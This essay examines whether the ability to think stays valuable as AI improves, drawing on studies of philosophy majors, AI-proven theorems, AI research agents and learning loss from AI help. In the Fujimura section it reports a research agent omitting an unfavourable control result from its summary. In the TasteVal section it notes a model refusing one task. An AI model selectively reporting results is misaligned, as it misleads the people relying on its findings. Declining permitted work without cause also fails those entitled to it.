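Most of the experiments did not follow students long enough to show whether the gains lasted. In *How to teach critical thinking*, a paper for the education department of New South Wales, Willingham (2019) describes the evidence on transfer as mixed but sees plenty of support for teaching specific thinking skills explicitly. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), which pooled research on university students, found that their critical thinking improved substantially over a normal degree, but that special efforts to teach it across the whole curriculum did not necessarily add any long-term gain. Students may therefore learn to think largely by studying their subjects, although some of the improvement could come from being four years older.

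### Whether philosophy makes people better thinkers

Philosophy is the closest thing universities offer to a degree in thinking, and its students do very well on tests of reasoning. But this may be because people who reason well are more likely to choose it. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already did much better than the general population on a test full of questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

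*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) tries to separate the effect of studying philosophy from the effect of who chooses it. It uses surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors, taken at the start of their first year and the end of their last. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57 per cent greater odds of majoring in philosophy. Students who reported more curiosity and open-mindedness at the start were also more likely to choose it.

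Prinzing and Vazquez then compared students at the end of their degrees, adjusting for the scores they started with. Advantages students had before university, such as a good school or educated parents, should already show in their SAT scores. If philosophy only attracted good thinkers and taught them nothing, its students would do no better than other students after this adjustment.

On the verbal part of the GRE, the graduate school admissions test, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800, while comparable students in other subjects averaged 540, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. On the LSAT, the law school admissions test, philosophy majors averaged 157 and the other students averaged 155, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Philosophy ranked first among 57 subjects on both the verbal GRE and the LSAT. It ranked 30th on the mathematical part of the GRE, where its students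 did no better than others.

Only some students take the GRE or LSAT, which could also skew the comparison. If only the best philosophy majors applied to graduate school while average students applied from other majors, philosophy would look better than it is. In that case, a high SAT score would predict taking the GRE or LSAT more strongly among philosophy majors than among others, and Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign that it did. They got the same results with a second method, which weighted students according to how likely they were to choose philosophy given their family background and other characteristics.

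The study cannot rule out that philosophy students already differed from others in ways the SAT doesn't measure. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logic. Suppose two students both score 600, but one has loved logic puzzles since childhood. She chooses philosophy and later does better on the LSAT, as she would have done after a history degree. Even after adjusting for SAT scores, her advantage would look like an effect of studying philosophy. Students who struggle with philosophy may also change subjects, which would raise the average of those who stay. Only an experiment that randomly assigned students to subjects could exclude these explanations, and few students would agree to that.

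The survey also included questions about habits of mind, such as how often students seek out new information or question their own views. Philosophy majors improved more than others on these, by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. These are the study's only figures on dispositions, and they are self-reported. A course that teaches students to admire open-mindedness may lead them to report more of it even if their habits have not changed.

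Even if the course accounts for the whole difference, the transfer is narrow. Philosophy students spend years reading difficult prose and taking arguments apart, and they improve on tests that require those same skills. Their mathematical reasoning doesn't improve. In Northwestern University's *AI Can't Soul Search*, the retired philosophy professor Kenneth Seeskin cites the study to argue that philosophy prepares students especially well for the age of AI. But the test scores come from students who graduated between 1994 and 2004, and neither test measures whether a person can recognize a fluent but false answer about an unfamiliar subject.

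### A layperson and a physician check the same advice

One of the encyclopedia's examples of critical thinking is a woman with an itchy red rash on her neck and chest. Two weeks earlier, she started taking blood pressure tablets containing a sulfa drug. Because she had once reacted to a similar drug, her pharmacist told her to watch for an allergic reaction. The day before the rash appeared, she began using a new cream. She also has a mark on the back of her hand, where she put no cream.

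Suppose she describes all this to a chatbot and gets a page of advice with six faults of different kinds. A physician checks the page, and so does a careful reasoner with no medical training, perhaps a philosophy graduate. The case is invented, and a good chatbot would now probably avoid most of these faults.

| Fault in the advice | Careful reasoner | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| It blames the cream because the rash came afterwards, and ignores the mark on her hand | Catches it | Catches it |
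| It recommends a 10 mg allergy tablet twice a day, and no more than 10 mg a day in total | Sees the contradiction but doesn't know which dose is right | Catches it and knows the right dose |
| It praises a treatment because nine in ten patients recovered within a week, without saying how many recover untreated | Catches it | Catches it, if she stops to think about the evidence |
| It cites a medical article that doesn't exist | Catches it by searching for the article | Catches it only if she searches too |
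| It rules out the blood-pressure tablets because drug allergies always appear within two days | Misses it, unless she happens to look it up | Catches it at once |
| It leaves out the signs that would make the rash an emergency, such as fever, blisters or sores in the mouth | Misses it, unless she asks what could make this dangerous | Catches it |

The reasoner is good at catching faults in how the advice fits together but bad at catching the last two faults, which are the most dangerous. A common kind of drug rash appears one to two weeks after the first dose, so the timing should increase suspicion of the tablets. The false claim would persuade the woman to keep taking them. The reasoner can follow the logic correctly and still be misled, because the conclusion does follow from the false premise. The encyclopedia entry itself relies on the rule that an allergic reaction to a sulfa drug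 generally appears soon after a person starts taking it. The woman in its example counts her two weeks without trouble as evidence against the tablets, though she stops taking them anyway, to be safe.

If the page makes twenty claims and each takes five minutes to look up, the reasoner will need an hour and forty minutes to check them all. The physician will spend five minutes on the one that looks odd, because her training has given her, among other things, a sense of where to look. The reasoner's best substitute is to ask the chatbot or a pharmacist a general question, such as "What would have to be true for this advice to be dangerous?"

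Physicians need the general habits too. Dewey described a doctor who sees the obvious symptoms of typhoid in a patient but doesn't decide on a diagnosis until she has asked more questions and done tests. A doctor who knows the disease but jumps to conclusions would do worse. A neurologist reading the advice about the rash might be closer to the layperson than to a skin specialist.

Language models are good at writing smooth, consistent text. As they improve, the errors that a careful reader can catch without knowing the subject will probably be among the first to disappear. The remaining errors would mostly be false facts and omissions, which take knowledge of the subject to catch.

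### What checking an AI's answer involves

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* that judging a chatbot's answer differs from judging a person's argument. A reader can inspect the premises and steps of a written argument but cannot see how a language model arrived at its answer, so they have to check it by comparing it with other sources, asking an expert or looking up the references. Lau, Low and colleagues also share Choudary and Van Alstyne's worry that fluent answers discourage people from looking further.

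Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire in six studies with 1,341 participants. It measures three tendencies: checking the source and content of what an AI produces, wanting to understand how the models work and where they fail, and reflecting on the wider consequences of relying on them. In the last study, participants judged whether a chatbot's statements were true. People who scored higher on the questionnaire checked more often and in more ways, and judged more accurately.

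This suggests that a disposition to check is worth having. But the questionnaire relies on self-reports, and the link with accuracy is a correlation. People who know more may be both more inclined to check and better at recognising a false statement. To find out how much the disposition itself contributes, researchers could train some participants to check, leave others untrained, and ask both groups to judge answers on subjects they know well and subjects they don't.

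Checking may also get easier with practice. Lau and colleagues suggest that it can become a routine, and that people can do part of it with search engines and other AI tools. A layperson who always asks for a source and opens it would catch the invented article in the medical example without any special talent. She would still have trouble noticing the missing warning signs, because they aren't on the page for her to look up.

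### Knowledge that is necessary but no longer earns much

Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of step 4, in which some habits of thought are general, people can learn them, and they are most useful to someone who also knows the subject. It does not support telling students to learn how to think instead of acquiring subject knowledge.

Expert knowledge can therefore fall in price and still be necessary for judging. Suppose a translator used to charge £200 to translate a contract from German, and a machine now does it for almost nothing. A client who needs to be certain pays her £40 to check the machine's translation. She needs just as much German as before, but she has to check five contracts to earn what she used to earn from translating one. As at the law firm, her income depends on how many more contracts the lower price brings in. If it brings in hardly any, fewer people will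 find it worth learning German to that standard, which takes as long as ever, although somebody still has to be able to read both versions.

Knowledge matters for asking questions as well as for judging answers. Matuschak's notes *What kinds of learning will be valuable* (updated November 2025) cite studies of intelligence officers, who noticed very different things in the same data when they had different frameworks in mind. Experts did better largely because they had more frameworks. Noticing what could be improved probably depends on knowledge in the same way. Matuschak also doubts that people could keep their judgement by studying only a few subjects, such as the great books, and leaving technical matters to machines, because so much power now lies in technical matters.

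How long the knowledge stays necessary depends on the task. Matuschak had to understand both JavaScript and Python to supervise GPT-4 when it translated code between them, because it made mistakes. But the task had a right answer, and the model had all the information it needed, so a better model would make that knowledge unnecessary. When people design software or plan a city, though, they often find out what they want only by doing the work, and they need the vocabulary of the field to explain it to a machine. A town councillor who has never heard of a setback, the distance between a building and the street, may dislike a row of new houses without being able to say what to change.

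## Whether machines can also do the thinking

A town councillor who has to tell a machine what to change is still doing part of the thinking. Step 5 of the popular argument is that people will keep this role, because machines do not choose questions and judge results as easily as they supply answers. Defenders of this step relied mostly on how chatbots worked at the time. Results from 2026 allow a better test, and the outcome depends on whether the questions are hard, novel or open-ended.

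### Hard questions

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles that share an edge gives five. Erdős conjectured an upper limit on the number of pairs, and experts believed him for eighty years.

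In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model, and it built its arrangements of points with tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. In Gans's model, AI only fills gaps between known answers, so this result fits only if a link between two distant fields counts as a gap.

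Nine mathematicians still had to check the AI's proof and rewrite it so that others could follow it. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), describes the proof as completely valid but much improved by the people who worked on it. Human mathematicians also strengthened the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, spent the evening after he heard the news wondering whether "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". In the paper he asks whether anyone can still name a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks.

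Up to this point, a machine had found the answer and experts had judged and improved it, which fitted the popular argument. Six months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis left people with less to do. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the prime numbers always stay close to their expected distribution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and proved it.

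Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Software checked the proof, and no person has read all of it.

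These two results are among many. OpenAI has also released mathematical papers in bulk, along with proofs in Lean. McBurnett checked by computer that all the Lean proofs were consistent, without claiming to understand any of them.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance, which counters the suspicion that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

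Step 5 therefore no longer holds for hard questions with checkable answers. Alpöge's guidance may have mattered a great deal, but few people could have given it, and he says it mattered less towards the end. Mathematicians are left mostly with work that no checker can do. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expects mathematicians to decide which results matter, how to present them and what to aim for next.

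### Novel questions

Outside mathematics, people usually have to answer new questions by experiment. Researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design good experiments and interpret the results correctly, which is close to what the popular argument means by knowing how to think. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on designing experiments and interpreting results.

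They wrote eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each task has a score that can go well above what an expert can reach. To separate taste from programming skill, they divided the work between two roles. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, described experiments in words and decided what to try next. A "Coder", always the same AI model, wrote the programs, ran them and reported the results without being told whether the Researcher was a person or a machine. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, over at most five days.

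Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Then 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 tried the tasks six times each.

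The main measure is how much computing the Researcher needed to reach a given score. If the best expert reached that score after 20 hours and a model after 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

| Model | Multiplier compared with the best expert attempt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
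| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore matched the best expert attempt with 2.3 times less computing. It refused one of the tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven barely changes the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. The comparison is strict on the model because it sets a typical run against the best human attempt, but it is also lenient because there were only about three experts per task, so their best attempt is far from the best that anyone could do.

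The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled steadily, about every 15 months. So recent models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their final results have not improved nearly as fast.

A buyer can also get more thinking from the Researcher itself. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the older Opus 5.0 with different amounts of reasoning, and its multiplier rose as it reasoned more. At the most extreme setting, it had to keep working while it waited for each experiment to finish, and it began writing down predictions and setting conditions for abandoning an experiment. This setting raised its multiplier by an estimated 38 per cent over its previous best setting and its cost by 53 per cent, although the gain in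 the multiplier could be due to chance.

Experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at checking whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied by chance when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A careful thinker might bring this general habit of checking to an AI's results, though a developer could probably also train a model to do it.

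The tasks were unusually well defined. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so they did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is the first part of their definition of taste. Feedback was also reliable and quick, with scoring usually taking less than ten minutes. By contrast, finding out whether a drug prevents dementia may take ten years, and there will never be a score that shows whether a theory of justice is right.

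To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5, an earlier model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts never faced the harder version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. In almost every run, both models built their own test of success. Shannon did something similar on a larger scale when he decided what a good account of information would look like, but the models had to guess a correct scoring method that already existed.

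Originality did not separate the models from the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions. Many adjusted a known recipe, others combined known parts, and some changed one of the parts. None contained a structural part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 72 per cent combined known parts and only 8 per cent changed one. Forty hours of computing may be too little for a real invention, or most good research may not need one.

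### Choosing the question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested whether an AI agent could come up with its own research question, which TasteVal leaves out. The agent received a document with rough instructions on where to look, wrote its own list of candidate questions, chose one, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Nobody advised it on the research. Fujimura reports all five runs of the final system, not just the best ones.

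All five runs produced a complete paper, with less than 12 hours of active work before the first draft. One paper was about whether satellite data can reveal changes in tree cover, and two were about mapping or comparing American wetlands. AI reviewers from two other companies judged the papers to be at or near the level of a workshop, a minor venue for early work. Their average ratings for novelty were 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, but nobody had checked their ratings against those of human reviewers.

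Over the five runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions, but they considered the same satellite dataset in every run and used it in four of the five papers. This was partly because their instructions required a recent technology, public data and a way to check the answer. Bao and colleagues found that people also tend to choose safe questions.

One sentence from a person changed what the agent researched. During development, Fujimura told the agent to work on computer science, and it did. In one of those runs, 7 of its 15 questions were about storage, caching or similar topics, which were the limits that the instructions had placed on the run. Fujimura then replaced the field with a sentence suggesting social problems and open data, and 14 of the next 15 questions were about social problems. Almost anyone could write such a sentence in a minute, so a contribution can be decisive without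 being scarce enough to pay well.

In these runs, one machine also judged another's work. In the last run, the agent claimed in its draft that its satellite measure improved the matching of wetlands. Its planned control with scrambled data had produced changes just as large, but the agent left that result out of the summary. A reviewing model from a different company caught the omission, and the agent rewrote its main conclusion.

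To choose a good question, a researcher also has to know whether someone has already answered it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training and that the models could not find by searching. When asked for a plain yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied. In its ordinary answers to the same questions, it made this clear only 8 per cent of the time. Those answers typically allowed that the exact question might be open but described earlier work as having covered most of it. All six leading systems had a similar gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

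The models were also accurate about questions that someone had studied, so this was not just a tendency to call everything new. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had wider gaps. A researcher who relied on the ordinary answers might drop an open question or think less of it.

This seems to support the popular argument, since the researcher who knows how to ask gets the better answer, but that skill may not stay valuable for long. The obvious way to ask, "Is this research question novel?", was among the phrasings that produced the widest gaps. Zyskind closed most of the gap with a fixed template that puts the model's yes-or-no judgement first and adds its own checks of the papers the model cited. This raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8 to 95 per cent. The model could already make the judgement, and a software company could build the template into its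 product.

### Open-ended questions

Whether a question is worth asking has no right answer, unlike whether it is new. *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and machines judge this. Six language models proposed hundreds of scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and hundreds of big questions for 2026. After several rounds of voting, ten professors and thirty AI agents instructed to act as professors each had ten votes to spread over a shortlist of thirty.

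Zhao and colleagues measured how far apart the human and AI votes were, on a scale where 0 means identical voting patterns. In the field of AI, the distance was 0.209 for past breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions. Seven professors voted for a question about how to build common standards for testing AI in the real world, but no AI agent did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that human judgement remains essential for deciding what to study next.

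The evidence for that is thin. In the earlier round, with graduate students, the distance was slightly larger for breakthroughs (0.394) than for questions (0.370). All thirty AI voters ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, so they were closer to one professor than to thirty. Differing from ten human votes also doesn't make the AI votes wrong. Two panels of professors might disagree just as much, and nobody will know for years which questions deserved the votes.

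The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Philosophy and AI* that AI deals with problems that have solutions and philosophers with problems that have none, so philosophers will be in demand when machines do everything else. He even expects them to become stars. In a reply to a reader, though, he accepts that AI might one day be better at philosophy than people. The difficulty of checking answers protects philosophers less than he suggests, because it also keeps customers from telling whether a philosopher's answer is better than a machine's.

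### Whether the choice has to be human

None of these studies shows that machines are unable to choose good questions. A stronger defence of the popular argument is that some choices belong to people even if machines can make them well. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make this case for science in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Somebody would still have to decide what to ask it and what to do with the answers.

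Heidari and Mohseni accept that a good enough AI might be able to predict what people want. But they argue that even if a machine could forecast an election result with certainty, announcing the forecast would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. People also form their values partly by arguing about them, so there may be nothing to predict until they have done so. Similarly, correctly predicting whether a patient would accept severe side effects for an extra year of life would not make the decision for her.

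This is a good argument about authority, and for some judgements it may justify the economists' assumption that only people can judge. But it does not show that the people who judge best will earn more. In an election, everyone has one vote however well they reason, and nobody pays them for it. Heidari and Mohseni would also let machines propose research agendas and take many routine decisions, but they want people to set the standards, to be able to give reasons for what they accept, and to keep a real power to refuse. Those roles give citizens good reason to learn to think, whether or not it raises their pay.

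Heidari and Mohseni also argue that someone has to answer for a decision. A scientist who misleads others can lose her reputation or her job, but at present no one can punish an AI system in that way. They concede that this could change, because communities decide whom to hold responsible. Until it does, accountability guarantees that some person keeps a role, but not that the role is a good one. Suppose a hospital's software chooses treatments better than its doctors do, and the law requires a doctor to sign each one. If she signs whatever appears, she contributes nothing except taking responsibility. If she overrules the software, she may choose a worse treatment, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that where AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance on average. One doctor could also sign for many patients.

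Their best argument is that people need a way to check whether an AI system is still accurate on new problems and still pursues human aims, and that this check must not depend entirely on the system itself. Until such checks exist, somebody has to understand the work well enough to contest it. The need for this understanding varies by field. The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, but medicine has no equivalent, and a clinical trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people in the trial.

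Even in mathematics, people can check a proof without understanding why the result holds. After the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Heidari and Mohseni would label such a result as verified but not yet understood and give priority to explaining it. They would still let doctors use a treatment that works before anybody knows how, as doctors have long done with lithium. A patient who only wants the cure therefore has no reason to pay for the explanation, so governments or foundations would have to fund it for the sake of understanding. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this money would then not go towards finding new cures.

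Understanding can be worth having for the person who gains it, even if a machine reached it first. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes years of dread that AI might make human discovery obsolete. He comes to think that the value of discovery lay in the joy of working something out, the understanding itself and the problems it solved, rather than in being first.

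### First-hand experience

The economist Michael Wong also thinks that some work will always be human, but not because it requires hard reasoning. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong 2026) starts with the furniture company IKEA, whose chatbot soon handled about 47 per cent of customer enquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers to advise customers on interior design by video or phone. Wong writes that, by the usual measures, the design work is no more complex than the work the chatbot took over. He thinks the difference is that a designer has to plan a room together with the person who will live in it.

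Wong divides skill into two kinds. The first is knowledge and analysis that people have written down, which AI can learn from text. The second comes from firsthand experience, such as a nurse's ability to sense that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not. Wong argues that AI has none of the second kind, and that more computing will not supply it, because no record contains what the nurse felt as she learned to sense this.

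What follows depends on whether the two kinds are complements or substitutes within a task. A doctor who gives a patient bad news needs both to know the medicine and to read the patient. A customer who wants to know when a shop opens does not mind if the answer comes without empathy. In Wong's formula, with equal weights and an example value for how easily one skill replaces the other, output in the first kind of task is

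2 ÷ (1/K + 1/F),

where K is knowledge and F is first-hand skill. If F is zero, output is zero, however large K is. In the second kind of task, with a different example value, output is ((√K + √F)/2)², which stays positive even when F is zero.

Suppose a person has 16 units of each skill, and so produces 16 units of output in either kind of task, while a machine has 100 units of knowledge.

| Machine's first-hand skill | Machine's output where both skills are needed | Machine's output where one can replace the other |
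|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 36 |
| 9 | 16.5 | 42.3 |

A machine with no first-hand skill takes over the second kind of task but can never do the first. As other goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on work that only humans can do, and its price rises because each human can attend to only so many people. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why concerts and schooling keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In Wong's main simulation, the price of first-hand skill rises to about 4.5 times its original level. The price of knowledge and analysis dips and then recovers to about 3.3 times its original level, because the remaining jobs need both.

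If Wong is right, the popular claim is wrong about which ability to develop. Machines can learn to do complicated legal research, while sensing a patient's distress remains a human task even though it looks simple. Good reasoning would still be valuable, but mainly in jobs that also need first-hand skill. The social skills that Gilman praises fit this view well. Wong also shows that knowledge can gain more value than first-hand skill if the tasks left to humans depend mostly on knowledge.

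The argument is weakest where it sets the machine's first-hand skill at zero. In the last row of the table, a machine with just over half the person's first-hand skill does better than she does at the task that was supposed to be safe. Wong insists that the machine has none of this skill because it lacks the experience, but a task may require only what experience teaches a person to do. One of his examples is noticing what a patient's posture reveals, which a system might learn from videos of patients and records of what happened to them next. The support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied seems to have learned some of the best agents' habits from old chats in a similar way.

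His experimental evidence is also old. In the 2023 study he cites, consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem designed to be beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. This result shows one model's limits at the time, but it cannot show that those limits are permanent.

### What a person can charge for judgement

Even if machines become better than people at every kind of thinking, economists have a standard reason to expect that people will still find work. Machine time is limited, so using a machine for one task leaves less time for others. People should therefore do the tasks where their disadvantage is proportionally smallest, which economists call their *comparative advantage*.

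Suppose a machine and a person can each either write reports or make judgements about which projects to pursue.

| | Reports per hour | Judgements per hour | Reports given up for each judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better than the person at both judging and writing reports. But in the time it takes to make one judgement, the machine could write ten reports, while the person could write only one in the time she takes. Output is therefore highest if she does the judging and the machine writes as much as it can. This seems to support the popular argument, because cheap machines push people towards judgement.

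Comparative advantage determines which work she should choose, but that work may not pay enough to live on. Suppose an hour of machine time costs $20, and the machine can write a report for 20 cents and make a judgement for $2. Nobody will pay her more than $2 for a judgement of the same quality, and each one takes her an hour, so she can earn at most $2 an hour. That is ten times what she would get for writing reports, but she still could not live on it.

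The most an expert can charge for a judgement rises and falls with the price of machine time. If demand pushes the price of a machine hour to $500, a machine's judgement costs $50 and she can charge up to $50 for hers. If the machines get cheaper or faster, that ceiling falls. TasteVal gives a rough idea of where it might already be for one kind of work. Each expert attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary for about 75 hours at $119 an hour. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282. If a laboratory would pay an expert only that much, she would earn less than $4 an hour, even before paying for the chip and the Coder. Experts earn far more than that because their jobs include things that TasteVal does not measure, such as deciding what to work on.

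A person can charge more than a machine if her judgement is better, if she catches errors the machine would miss, or if buyers want the judgement to come from a human. A defendant may insist on a human judge, and a patient may want to hear a diagnosis from someone who has sat with frightened people before. Such preferences could support many well-paid jobs, and the arguments about authority and accountability give people reasons to hold them. But these customers are paying partly for a human presence, so the best thinkers would earn more than others in those jobs only if customers, or the institutions that hire for them, can tell who thinks well and care about the difference.

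## Whether people keep the skill when machines answer for them

Anyone whose judgement is better than a machine's had to learn it, and most people will now learn with AI available. Step 6 of the popular argument is that good judgement will stay scarce and that people who use AI can still acquire it. Researchers have begun to test the second claim by letting people learn with AI and then taking it away.

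### Saving effort and losing practice

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool. People did this long before AI, with shopping lists and calculators, and usually benefited. Someone who uses a calculator to work out mortgage payments can concentrate on whether to buy the house. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a report on a workshop of researchers and designers, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) ask when "lazy" simply becomes "resource reallocation".

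But doing a task may also be how a person learns it. In the research review *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. An experienced accountant loses little when software reconciles the next account, but a trainee who has reconciled only three may never learn to recognize a suspicious entry.

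### What people can do once the AI is gone

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly give some people AI help and then test everyone without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran one with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In each of four sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

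| What pupils had while practising | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same, so its safeguards prevented the harm but didn't teach pupils more than a textbook did. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

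Pupils most often asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", and its replies were right only 51 per cent of the time. Yet Bastani and colleagues found little sign that these errors caused the poor exam results. They think the pupils used the tool as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems. If so, a more accurate AI would harm exam results just as much.

A newer experiment supports that. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems, and gave some of them an assistant that ran on GPT-5 and already had the correct solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes they removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. The group that had the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the group that never had it, and skipped more of them.

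That gap is probably overstated, because the researchers dropped participants who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those whom the AI had helped. The researchers fixed this flaw in a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. The difference in skipped problems in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying.

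In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none had used before, and let half consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The half with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent and the other half about 67. Shen and Tamkin also call this a fall of 17 per cent, but they mean 17 marks out of 100, which is a quarter of the other group's score. The Turkish pupils, by comparison, lost about five marks out of 100.

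The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. They fell furthest behind the programmers without AI in finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. People need this skill to check a machine's code, so in this experiment AI most weakened the kind of judgement that, according to the popular argument, will gain value.

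In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the result proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers concluded. The study's design gives some reason for doubt, because Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for a year would have more reason to learn how it worked.

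### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
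| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts did nearly as well as those without AI. They took two and a half minutes longer than the people who had the AI do everything, which is little extra time for understanding the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

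Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading it can be to compare people by how they chose to use AI. People who used it mainly to get answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those who had no AI. Both of these groups worked without its help, so the people who ignored it must have differed in some other way, such as enjoying fractions more. Similar differences may partly explain the low scores of the people who wanted answers.

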